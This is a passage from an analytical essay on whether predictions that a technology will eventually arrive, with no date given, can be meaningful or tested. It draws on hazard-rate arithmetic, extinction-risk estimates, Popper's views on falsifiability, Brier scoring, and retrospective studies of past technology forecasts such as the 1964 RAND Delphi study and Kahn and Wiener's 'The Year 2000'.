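If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the chance that X still hasn't arrived is 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000. This chance shrinks towards zero, so P(ever) is 1. The same is true for any constant rate above zero, which is why it is so hard to answer "never" when Bostrom increases the number of years.

The same is true of a chain of steps. If each step has a constant yearly chance of success once the previous one is complete, people will eventually finish the whole chain. Bostrom is right that a chain's length alone only causes delay, as long as research never stops and the chance of completing a step doesn't fade away.

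If the chance does fade, the result depends on how fast. Let *h*ₜ = 1/(*t* + 1)², so the chance of success is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance that X is still missing after each of those years is 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over *T* years gives (*T* + 2)/(2(*T* + 1)), which falls towards one half as *T* grows. People who try for ever under these conditions have exactly a 50% chance of ever succeeding, even though success is possible every year.

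If the hazard rate declines more slowly, as with *h*ₜ = 1/(*t* + 1), the chance that X is still missing after *T* years is 1/(*T* + 1), which falls to zero. X is then certain to arrive, though the mean wait is infinite. More generally, when no single year's chance is 100%, arrival is certain if and only if the hazard rates of all future years add up to infinity. Bostrom similarly writes that a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering will break the cycle with probability one unless the chance of a breakout "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate".

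The hazard rate of a difficult technology might fall over time, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and funders may give up after repeated failures. It might also rise, as better tools and cheaper computing bring the problem within reach of more people. The conjecture requires that, for every important capability, the rate never falls fast enough for its total over time to be finite. That is quite plausible for a technology that needs only better versions of existing tools, but much less plausible for one that needs a discovery nobody knows how to look for.

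Extra years can't make up for doubt about feasibility. Someone who gives a technology a 70% chance of being feasible can't give it more than a 70% chance of ever arriving, however long research lasts.

### When research may end first

So far nothing has been able to stop the research. Let *e* be the chance each year that humanity goes extinct or that research ends permanently for some other reason. If *h* and *e* are constant and the two events can't happen in the same year, the chance that X arrives in year *t* is *h*(1 − *h* − *e*)^(*t*−1). Adding this up over all years gives

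P(ever) = *h*/(*h* + *e*).

The chance that X ever arrives depends only on the ratio of *h*, its yearly chance of arriving while research continues, to *e*, the yearly chance that research ends. Suppose *e* is 0.1%. Someone who expects X to take 500 years on average, if nothing interrupts the work, has an *h* of 0.2% and should give X a 67% chance of ever arriving. Someone who expects it to take 5,000 years has an *h* of 0.02% and should give it 17%. Their disagreement about the date is therefore also a disagreement about whether X is likely to arrive at all. With this value of *e*, X is more likely than not to arrive if the mean wait without interruption is under 1,000 years.

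Published estimates of the risk to humanity vary widely. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%, or about 0.07% a year if the risk is spread evenly. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year. Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. The paper's best guess for extinction from natural hazards alone is at most 0.05% per century. The table converts these figures into chances that X ever arrives.

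| Annual chance that research ends for good | Mean wait of 50 years | Mean wait of 500 years | Mean wait of 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (natural hazards only) | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.07% (from Leslie's estimate) | 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.1% (the example above) | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.18% (from Ord's estimate) | 92% | 53% | 10% |

None of these inputs is secure. Leslie's estimate rests partly on the Doomsday argument, controversial probabilistic reasoning that makes early extinction look more likely. Bostrom adds that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can check the accuracy of Ord's figure. But the table's main result doesn't depend on any one of these estimates being right. If natural hazards are the only risk, timelines of 50 and 5,000 years lead to nearly the same forecast, but with either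 of the larger estimates they lead to very different ones. A writer who treats arrival as common ground is therefore taking a position on the risk of extinction, even if the essay doesn't mention it.

Karnofsky's imagined conservative, who expects galactic expansion to become possible after 100,000 years, is an extreme case. If 100,000 years is the mean wait and *e* is 0.1% a year, the chance that humanity ever gets the ability is about 1%. For the conservative to be 90% confident, *e* would have to be about one in 900,000 a year. Collapses don't count towards *e* if civilisation recovers from them, and Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. So the many fallen civilisations in Karnofsky's story weaken the forecast only because any collapse could kill everyone.

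The possibility of extinction also changes the conclusion about long chains. Suppose X takes ten steps, each with a mean wait of 100 years, and *e* is again 0.1%. Humanity has a 91% chance of completing any given step before research ends, but only a 39% chance of completing all ten. A single breakthrough with a mean wait of 1,000 years would have a 50% chance, even though the total mean wait is the same, because one breakthrough is more likely to come very early than ten in a row. Bostrom's reply that many steps only take longer is therefore true only if nothing can end research.

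### When different dates do not matter

The formula assumes that *e* stays constant, but there are reasons to think it won't. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries may be a critical period. If humanity gets through it, a superintelligence might guide civilisation with much better foresight, or self-sustaining space colonies might mean that no single disaster could kill everyone. Humanity might also have already made, and survived, all the dangerous inventions.

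If *e* is 0.1% a year for 500 years and then drops to zero, X has a 74% chance of arriving with a mean wait of 500 years and a 62% chance with a mean wait of 5,000 years. The gap shrinks from fifty percentage points to twelve. Even someone who expects a mean wait of a million years should put the chance at about 61%, which is the chance of surviving the first five centuries. In this case, people who disagree about dates roughly agree about whether X will arrive.

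But two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting the risk to fall depend on technologies that don't exist yet. If X is settling other planets, someone who expects it to take 5,000 years can't also count on space settlements to make humanity safe in 500. The same goes for superintelligence. A forecaster can use a falling *e* to support a prediction about a distant technology only if something that will happen sooner causes the fall.

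Another reason for agreement is that *h* and *e* may both depend on the general pace of research. Most of the risk in the larger estimates comes from technology rather than from asteroids and volcanoes. Someone who expects technology and its dangers to develop at a tenth of the speed would lower *h* from 0.2% to 0.02% and *e* from 0.1% to 0.01%, which leaves the chance that X ever arrives at 67%. A person who expects slow progress everywhere can therefore be as confident as a faster forecaster that X will eventually come, but someone whose timeline is long because X in particular seems very hard should usually be less confident.

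### Choosing not to build

The formulas treat *h* as if it were a fact about X, like the half-life of a radioactive element, but it also depends on what people decide to do. This is the main complaint of critics who find technological determinism in the conjecture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines strong determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Cremer and Kemp cite the conjecture when discussing researchers who, in their view, treat technological progress as nearly autonomous and so seldom ask how to stop it. They point out that scholars of science and technology largely dismiss determinism, and that people used steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. They add that early factory owners chose coal-fired engines over more reliable water mills because the engines could stand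 in cities, close to large numbers of desperate workers.

These examples show that social choices affect when a technology spreads and what form it takes. They don't count against the conjecture, because people did eventually obtain steam power. Bostrom says his view doesn't require strong determinism. He allows that if history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time, or be replaced by a slow trickle of invention. His view requires only that the trickle would eventually lead to the same basic capabilities.

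Dafoe has a theory of why a possible technology might eventually arrive. He told 80,000 Hours that when he began his doctorate, his department regarded determinism as a straw man. His colleagues studied how particular people made particular decisions, and found that the bicycle and the aeroplane could have ended up with different shapes. Dafoe thinks they were right about details like these but had no good way to explain long-run trends. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves, but reject the idea that the Moon affects the water level because nobody has yet explained how it could.

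His own explanation is military and economic competition. Technology only opens a door, he says, and competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a useful technology until a rival adopts it, but then it must adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival. His best example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country lost the technology. That lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan was learning every industrial art it could from the West. Japan had been free to give up guns, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone.

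Competition of this kind can raise *h* for capabilities that help one group defeat or outproduce another, and machine intelligence and molecular manufacturing could plausibly do both. It raises *h* much less for capabilities without such an advantage. For example, a colony that takes thousands of years to reach another star can't help its founders win a war at home. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now shares much more of its culture, which may make it easier for societies to refuse a technology.

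Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, though many still need proper study. He argues on Verfassungsblog that such cases are easy to miss because people forget weapons that were planned but never built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when it was really dropped because of cost, politics or fear of the consequences. If he is right, the historical record makes progress look more inevitable than it was.

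He found that certain features seem to have encouraged restraint, including long development plans with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. The path to nanotechnology may include a similar "product desert". Bostrom considers difficulty and unwillingness as separate explanations for a plateau, but in practice a long chain of feasible steps may be why people lose the will to take them. In that case, *h* falls well before anyone has shown that the technology is out of reach.

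Maas's cases have lasted for decades or at most centuries, however, whereas Bostrom says that relinquishment would have to be both global and permanent to prevent a capability for good. Japan's experience supports the demand that it be global, since the pressure to give way came from outside, but a single world authority would face no outside pressure. Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers the possibility that at some level of technology civilisation would almost certainly be devastated by default. As Cremer and Kemp report, he suggests that preventing this might require worldwide real-time surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance. They object that such a system would help autocrats, and Bostrom himself considers giving up technological development "hardly realistic". Still, a state with those powers could also stop underground research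 everywhere, which Bostrom found so hard to imagine in his earlier essay.

A ban on one technology is less demanding than a halt to all research. It would make the conjecture false in the second way Bostrom describes, because the conjecture's condition would still hold. But as general knowledge advances, the banned technology gets easier to develop, so the ban must stop smaller and smaller groups.

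Whether a ban could be permanent also depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given year. If that chance stays constant, the ban will eventually fail, just as a technology with a constant chance of arriving each year will eventually arrive. The ban can last for ever only if the chance falls fast enough, perhaps because the authorities get better at enforcement or people stop wanting what it forbids. Bostrom concedes that a very stable political system, supported by surveillance and population control, might keep the world in complete stasis.

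But a ban may not have to be permanent to succeed. If research will end one day anyway, the ban only has to last until then. With *e* at 0.1% a year, a ban that would hold for 5,000 years on average has an 83% chance of never being broken. This is the same calculation that gave X only a 17% chance, with the ban's failure in place of the technology's arrival. But if the risk of extinction falls to nearly zero after a few centuries, the ban has to last as long as Bostrom says.

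## Whether a prediction without a deadline can be tested

If a forecaster says that people will one day build X, and nobody has built it a thousand years later, the forecast could still come true. In the 1930s, Popper called a statement such as "there are white ravens", which mentions no particular place or time, a purely existential statement. One white raven would verify it, but no observation could refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. "X will exist at some time" has the same form. Laws of nature have the opposite property, since one white raven would refute "all ravens are black" but no number of black ravens could prove it.

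A sceptic who answers Bostrom's challenge with "never" therefore makes the more testable claim. A single working X would refute "nobody will ever build X" whenever it appeared, although no amount of waiting could confirm the claim.

Popper used refutability to separate empirical science from everything else, so he left purely existential statements outside it. His extreme example was the claim that some spell summons the devil. In a passage reproduced in an online discussion, *Karl Popper summoning demons*, he grants that he could easily have changed his criterion to admit statements that people can verify in principle, but he wanted to be free to reject the spell on grounds other than observation. Under his classification, people who argue about undated predictions need reasons other than a failed test, though the classification doesn't make those predictions false or meaningless.

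"People will develop X" is not quite a purely existential statement, because it concerns one species. The prediction would be refuted if humanity died out without developing X, though nobody would be left to record this.

Waiting can still lower a reasonable person's confidence. Let *f* be the probability that X is feasible and *h* the yearly chance that it arrives if it is. After *T* years of research without X, the probability that it is feasible falls to

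*f*(1 − *h*)^*T* / (*f*(1 − *h*)^*T* + 1 − *f*).

If *f* is 70%, a century of failure lowers it to 46% when *h* is 1%, but leaves it at about 70% when *h* is 0.01%. A forecaster who won't give even a rough value for *h* can't say which of these is right, so a century of failure counts against X only for people who have at least a rough timeline.

### Keeping score

Forecasting researchers insist on deadlines so that they can check predictions. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) described tournaments he helped to run for the US intelligence agencies, in which thousands of people gave explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within set periods. In 2011, for example, participants forecast who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the following year, and by the end of 2012 anyone could check the answer. The organisers also invited some pundits to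 compete, but more than 90% declined, a few of them explaining that they were not in the prediction business. Pundits tend to write that something "could" or "might" happen, which people take to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, and they leave out the conditions and the time frame, so nobody can assess their accuracy.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* gives the example of a 60% forecast of rain, which scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. This forecast can be scored because *o* is known once the day ends.

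Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability that people will one day build X. If they do, the score is 0.01. If they never do, the score should be 0.81, but a scorer can never set *o* to 0 because X might still arrive later. Until X arrives, *o* has no value and the score can't be calculated. Adding "by 2050" to the forecast means it can be scored by the end of 2050.

Scoring undated forecasts as they come true, and leaving the rest pending, would make things worse. Suppose someone gives each of ten technologies a 99% chance of eventually arriving, and three arrive by 2050. The average score on those three is 0.0001, which looks almost perfect. If the forecaster had given each a 99% chance of arriving *by 2050*, the average over all ten would be 0.69, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

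Ignoring misses also distorts forecasters' incentives. A person who believes the probability is *q* but states *r* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*². This is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* equals *q*, so the score rewards honesty. If misses never count, the second term disappears and forecasters get the best expected score by stating 100% for every prediction.

### "I don't know when, but they will"

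In November 2010, 23 people, including American economists and investors, signed an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, about its plan to buy large quantities of bonds. They warned in the letter, which is on the Hoover Institution's website, that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was low. For Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), reporters interviewed nine of the signatories, and everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed them to an earlier post in which he had asked readers to notice the word "risk" and "note the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". He then predicted that core inflation would go above 2%, but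 said he didn't know when.

Inflation did rise, and in 2022 it peaked at more than 6%. By then there had been a pandemic and another, much larger, round of bond purchases. It is hard to say whether this vindicates the letter, because the signatories had not specified how soon the 2010 purchases were supposed to have their effect. The longer a prediction stays open, the more chances it has to come true for reasons the forecaster never thought of. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the predicted event will happen, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the forecaster's next prediction.

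Tetlock met the same defence in an earlier study of some 28,000 expert predictions. The experts who organised their thinking around one big idea did no better than random guessing. Life Itself quotes him as saying that when their predictions failed, they would tell him "Just wait". He could count those predictions as misses because they had deadlines. Some of the experts may have been right to ask for patience, since the outcome they predicted could still happen after the deadline.

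### Chace's rule

Chace proposes a remedy he calls Calum's Rule: "Forecasts should specify the time frame." He wants everyone to give a date even though he accepts something close to premise 5, that the parties agree on what is coming. Other writers take that agreement as permission to leave the date out. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligence on the grounds that it was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Etzioni was relying on a survey in which most respondents thought it would take at least 25 years. Someone who considers 25 years soon could argue with him for a long time before they discovered that they expected the same thing.

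Chace suspects that the quarrel over whether machines will cause mass unemployment is similar. He writes that the technology executives who deny it mostly think five or ten years ahead, and that over that period they are surely right. But one of the executives he quotes, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, said, "There are many things AI will never be able to do", and went on to mention real empathy and real common sense. That claim covers all future AI, not just the next ten years, and adding a date wouldn't change that. Chace's own evidence suggests that his rule would end some disputes and show that others are about more than timing.

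The rule need not burden writers who leave timelines out of their arguments, because they can give a time frame as a spread of probabilities, such as 10% by 2050, 50% by 2200 and 80% ever. Later generations can score the first two figures. A writer can give these probabilities and still make an argument that works for any date in that range.

### Proofs, conditions and milestones

An existential claim can be refuted without waiting if it conflicts with a well-tested law. Popper pointed out that the conservation of energy amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a prediction that engineers will build one some day conflicts with that law. Undated predictions can be refuted this way only if premise 1 is false. Once both sides accept that X is physically possible, the remaining worries are that the steps are too hard, that research will end or that nobody will want X, and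 physics is unlikely to settle any of those.

Bostrom makes a more modest defence of long-range prediction. He argues that the future is predictable to some degree if forecasters can rule out even one scenario, even if they can't identify the one that will happen. An undated prediction that X will arrive rules out every future in which X never arrives, but no observation made by 2100, or any later date, could show that the prediction is false.

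A forecaster can make a prediction testable without naming a year by predicting the order of events. "People will build self-copying factories before they settle another star system" has no date, but settlers who arrived without such factories would refute it. A forecaster can also set a deadline that runs from an event, like Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years for dismantling Mercury. That figure can't be tested today, but people could check it 31 years after the first self-expanding factory opened there.

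Adding a condition can also help make a prediction testable. According to Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, Popper liked predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B, and condemned those of the form "A will happen". "If research continues, people will develop X" resembles the first kind, but nobody can finish testing it, because after 500 years of research without X, the forecaster can ask for 500 more.

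The condition therefore needs a limit, though the limit can be an amount of work instead of a date. "If people put 300,000 researcher-years into X, there is a 70% chance that they will succeed" is a forecast that somebody could eventually score, and it doesn't require a guess about how fast the money will come. This kind of forecast seems very well suited to writers who set timelines aside. But it can't be scored if nobody does the work, and if the condition is vague, the forecaster can say afterwards that nobody met it. For example, a determined defender of Bostrom's conjecture could say of any disappointing century that research had effectively ceased.

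Dated milestones give an earlier test. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets in advance and keep scorecards to encourage each other to honour them. Suppose an observer gives molecular manufacturing a 50% chance of being feasible, and both schools agree that a laboratory demonstration has a 60% chance of happening by 2040 if molecular manufacturing is feasible and a 10% chance if it isn't. The observer should raise that estimate to 86% if the demonstration happens by 2040 and lower it to 31% if it doesn't.

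Both believers and skeptics can lose a bet on a demonstration by 2040, but believers risk little if they say that progress may take centuries. Suppose they give the demonstration only a 12% chance of happening by then, even if molecular manufacturing is feasible. A miss would lower an observer's confidence in feasibility only from 50% to about 47%. Milestones can therefore test only forecasters who commit to some view about the pace of progress.

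### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper had another argument, which would rule out many long-range forecasts even if they came with a date. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, uses it against longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. It runs as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
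2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that it is a mistake, which he called historicism, to look for laws of historical development. His argument rests mainly on the claim that we can't predict the growth of scientific knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

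The historicists Popper described had something in common with writers who leave timelines open. They admitted that nobody could predict the dates of revolutions, but thought the scope of their forecasts might make up for the vague timing. As a young man, Popper himself believed for a while in the Marxist version, which held that socialism was bound to come and that everybody had a duty to help it along.

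Max Daniel, a longtermist researcher, objected that climate scientists also make long-range predictions, and that forecasting AI is harder but not different in kind. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold at all times and places, whereas AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. Astronomers can use physical laws to predict that two moons of Uranus will collide in a million years, but extending the trend of a child who grows a foot a year would wrongly predict a height of fifty feet at age fifty.

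This useful distinction separates the premises of the argument for bracketing timelines without refuting the argument. Premise 1 rests on laws, while premises 3 and 4, that people will complete the steps and that research will last long enough, depend on something much more like a trend. Popper's second step is also about the *content* of future knowledge. Someone who can't describe the cure for a disease may still have good grounds for thinking that researchers will probably find one. Masrani calls it "completely nonsensical" to predict artificial general intelligence within 50 years, but that forecast at least has a deadline.

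Drexler answered this kind of argument in *Engines of Creation*. He agreed that predicting the content of new scientific knowledge is logically impossible, but thought that predicting future technology is merely difficult, because engineers can design a device from science they already have. This is a good answer for the design, but building the device may still take practical knowledge that nobody has, such as how to make diamondoid in bulk, and Popper's argument applies to that knowledge too.

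How much the answer covers depends on what is missing:

| Technology | What present science supplies | What somebody would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Probes to other stars | The rocket equation; the energy in nuclear fuel | How to build reliable engines and small self-copying factories |
| Molecular manufacturing | The chemistry and mechanics of small parts | Whether any route leads from present tools to the advanced designs |
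| A superconductor that works in everyday conditions | The quantum mechanics of materials | Which material, if any, would do it |
| Halting human ageing | Examples of animals that age very slowly | Which changes in the body cause ageing, and how to reverse them safely |
| Copying a mind from a scanned brain | The physics and chemistry of neurons | Which details of the brain the copy must preserve |
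| Wormholes for travel | Solutions of Einstein's equations | Whether the exotic matter they need can exist in sufficient quantity |

Drexler's answer works best for the probes, where the gaps are mostly in engineering. It works for molecular manufacturing to the extent that his designs are sound. It doesn't cover wormholes, which would need new physics. It also doesn't cover the superconductor, the end of ageing or the copied mind, which may require no new fundamental laws but each depend on a scientific discovery whose content nobody can state in advance.

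Artificial intelligence is hard to classify this way. Engineers have made rapid progress by training larger neural networks and then testing what they can do, without a theory that reliably predicts the results. Without a science of intelligence, nobody could have used Drexler's method to show beforehand that this approach would work.

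## How past forecasts did on whether and on when

Harford (2014), in *How to see into the future*, describes "Only my timing was wrong" as the standard excuse for failed stock market forecasts. Writers who set timelines aside rely on a more respectable version of this excuse, that people can foresee whether a technology will arrive even if they are bad at foreseeing when. A scorer can check this claim by marking old dated forecasts twice, once for whether the event ever happened and once for whether it happened near the predicted year.

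Forecasts can't score worse on "whether" than on "when", since anything that arrives on time also arrives. A better score on "whether" is therefore not evidence of skill by itself. Comparing one kind of forecast with another, or with an uninformed person's guesses, is more useful.

### Experts on "if", trends on "when"

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods in this way. The paper came out of a project for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting tools. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project first verified 310 forecasts, and an extension in 2012 raised the number to 1,055. For the extension, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents,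 judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found out what had happened to about half.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The other seven were the technology's field, maturity and complexity, the type of prediction, where the forecast came from, the region it was about, and the kind of publication it appeared in. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Forecasts that got the date wrong were as likely to be too early as too late.

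Asking experts produced the highest number of forecasts whose events had happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better for predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods are better for predicting when. A plausible reason is that specialists know which goals are technically realistic and who is working on them, but may know little about the funding, regulation and supply chains that also affect the date.

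This result would help writers who predict a technology without saying when it will arrive, because they usually have expert judgement to go on and no trend to extend. But a later study using the same scoring method had the opposite result.

### The follow-up

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts made at least ten years ahead, so it commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, a co-author of the first study. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. The team verified 435 of them.

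Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The team also recorded whether each event had happened at all. The figures below combine the two records, leaving out 12 forecasts with extreme timing errors and two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

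| Method | Forecasts | Happened at any date | Happened on time | On time, among those that happened | Average timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (17%) | 53% | 10.1 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (31%) | 63% | 6.7 |
| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (38%) | 65% | 5.0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (42%) | 60% | 7.3 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (49%) | 73% | 5.4 |

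Expert forecasts did worst both on whether something would happen and on when. Including the extreme cases that had been left out hardly improves their standing, since 22 of 61 expert forecasts then came true at some date, compared with 54 of 80 forecasts based on quantitative trends.

I would not conclude from this that experts are bad at "whether", because the methods were used on different questions. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report on scientific and technical breakthroughs, while half of the quantitative ones came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population. A growing population will pass almost any moderately higher figure eventually, so only the date is uncertain, whereas a breakthrough may never come. A forecaster's score on "whether" evidently depends a great deal on the choice of subject, which could also have helped the experts in the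 first study.

The follow-up does allow a rough test of the excuse that only the timing was wrong. Of the 270 failed forecasts, including those in the two smallest groups, 84 (31%) were of events that happened at a different time than predicted, sometimes earlier. The events in the other 186 had not happened when the team checked, though some still could.

### What counts as better than guessing

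Mullins compared each method with a random guess, which she expected to be right 21% of the time. She assumed that the event was equally likely to occur in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast counts as correct if the event falls within a seven-year window, so a guess has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of being right. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window and a 32% chance. Averaging over forecasts of 1 to 36 years gives 21%.

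The experts did slightly worse than this, at 17%. Mullins nevertheless reports that every method beats an uninformed guess, because her test could not rule out that each method was at least as good as guessing. That is much weaker than showing that each method was better, and the experts' result is compatible with no skill at all.

The benchmark also assumes that the event will happen at some point in the 59 years, which is itself in doubt. If only a third of the experts' events were ever going to occur, a random date would have been right about 7% of the time, and 17% would look respectable. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, says he does not find the random-guess models in either study convincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the second study.

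The widening window also affects comparisons between short and long forecasts, because it allows a 30-year forecast an error of nine years and a ten-year forecast only three. Mullins found that forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years succeeded at nearly the same rate (34%, 33% and 37%), and concluded that none of the three was more accurate. By her benchmark, however, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while those of more than 20 years did about as well as guessing. Guesses for that longest group would succeed between 23% and 38% of the time, depending on the forecast's length.

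### The RAND panel of 1964

Those expert forecasts came from the first published Delphi study. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers, often with the reasons for extreme ones, and can then revise their own. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran this one at RAND, an American think tank. Their 82 panellists, who included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, forecast breakthroughs up to 2000 and beyond.

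In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) looks back at an earlier report and lists 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, automated translation, centralised data banks and more reliable weather forecasts. He also lists five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars and a world population below six billion in 2000. Mullins's team checked 61 forecasts from the same report and found that at most 11 had come true on time.

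These conflict less than they seem to. Gordon calls his review cursory, gives examples rather than a full count, and ignores the dates. Some of the correct forecasts he lists were also fairly safe. Oral contraceptives, for instance, had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

The wording of the forecasts also leaves room for disagreement. The panel forecast "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Gordon counts this as a miss, presumably because no single treatment protects people against all of them. Mullins's researchers noticed that vaccines against particular diseases had been available since the early 1900s, so by that reading the forecast was already true decades before it was made. They had the same problem with a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", expected by 1984, because soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. Muehlhauser asks how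 accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as "reliable", and how many people need access to a data store before access is "wide". Depending on the answer to the second question, the panel's forecast of a central data store came true in any of several decades.

Other Delphi surveys have done better. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a review of a long-term Delphi on health care found its predictions accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%), though with so few issues the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 91%. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* reports that experts in a 2009–2011 Finnish Delphi on illegal drugs found it easier to foresee that existing trends would continue than to foresee changes. They expected addiction care to move towards ordinary primary care, but it became more specialised.

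Experiments give the Delphi method some support, but they don't help much here. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that compared Delphi panels with other groups. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in one. Against simple averages of estimates from people who never interacted, it was more accurate in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students, and some asked for facts that anyone could look up, such as the diameter of Jupiter, rather than for something nobody can look up, such as whether a technology will ever exist.

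Rowe and Wright also describe experiments, including one by Parenté and colleagues in 1984, in which showing panellists the group's answers either made no difference to accuracy or reduced it. Most such experiments showed only averages. When Rowe and Wright let panellists see one another's reasons, the panellists changed their minds less often, but their changes tended to be improvements. Panels usually converge from round to round, and a panel that has seen only averages may converge simply because people dislike standing out. Its final agreement that a technology is coming would then be little better as evidence than the panellists' initial opinions.

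### The hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to grade the forecasts. The best-rated included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

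About 45% of the forecasts passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compares this with what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They also listed "less likely" innovations, at odds that Muehlhauser translates as up to 83%, so they must have thought each of the first hundred was likelier than that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

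Muehlhauser notes that Kahn and Wiener said they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, that many items were ambiguous, and that nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out which forecasts were obvious at the time. He still thinks they were hugely overconfident, and I think he is right, at least about their forecasts of what would arrive by 2000.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright's judges rated about 80% of forecasts in computing and communication as correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. An older review by George Wise, which *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* summarises, found a similar spread, from 18% right for housing technology to 78% in the most successful field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their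 data. Computing may have been easier to forecast because it followed an unusually long and regular trend. Whatever the reason, a good record in computing is weak support for a forecast about ageing or space settlement.

Albright's grading is unusual because it allows for lateness. Judges rated each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", numbered from 1 to 5, and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. But averaging loses some of this information. If four judges say "Okay" and four say "Oops", the average is 3, or "Not Yet", even though no judge chose it. About 55 of the hundred forecasts failed, and the pass rate doesn't show how many of those were late rather than wrong.

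### Late or never

An undated prediction that hasn't come true yet is an example of what statisticians call censoring. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because they know only the minimum time that each of those patients survived. Suppose somebody made 100 undated predictions 30 years ago, and 60 have come true. Any number of the other 40 may still come true, so the final success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the observations alone can't narrow that range.

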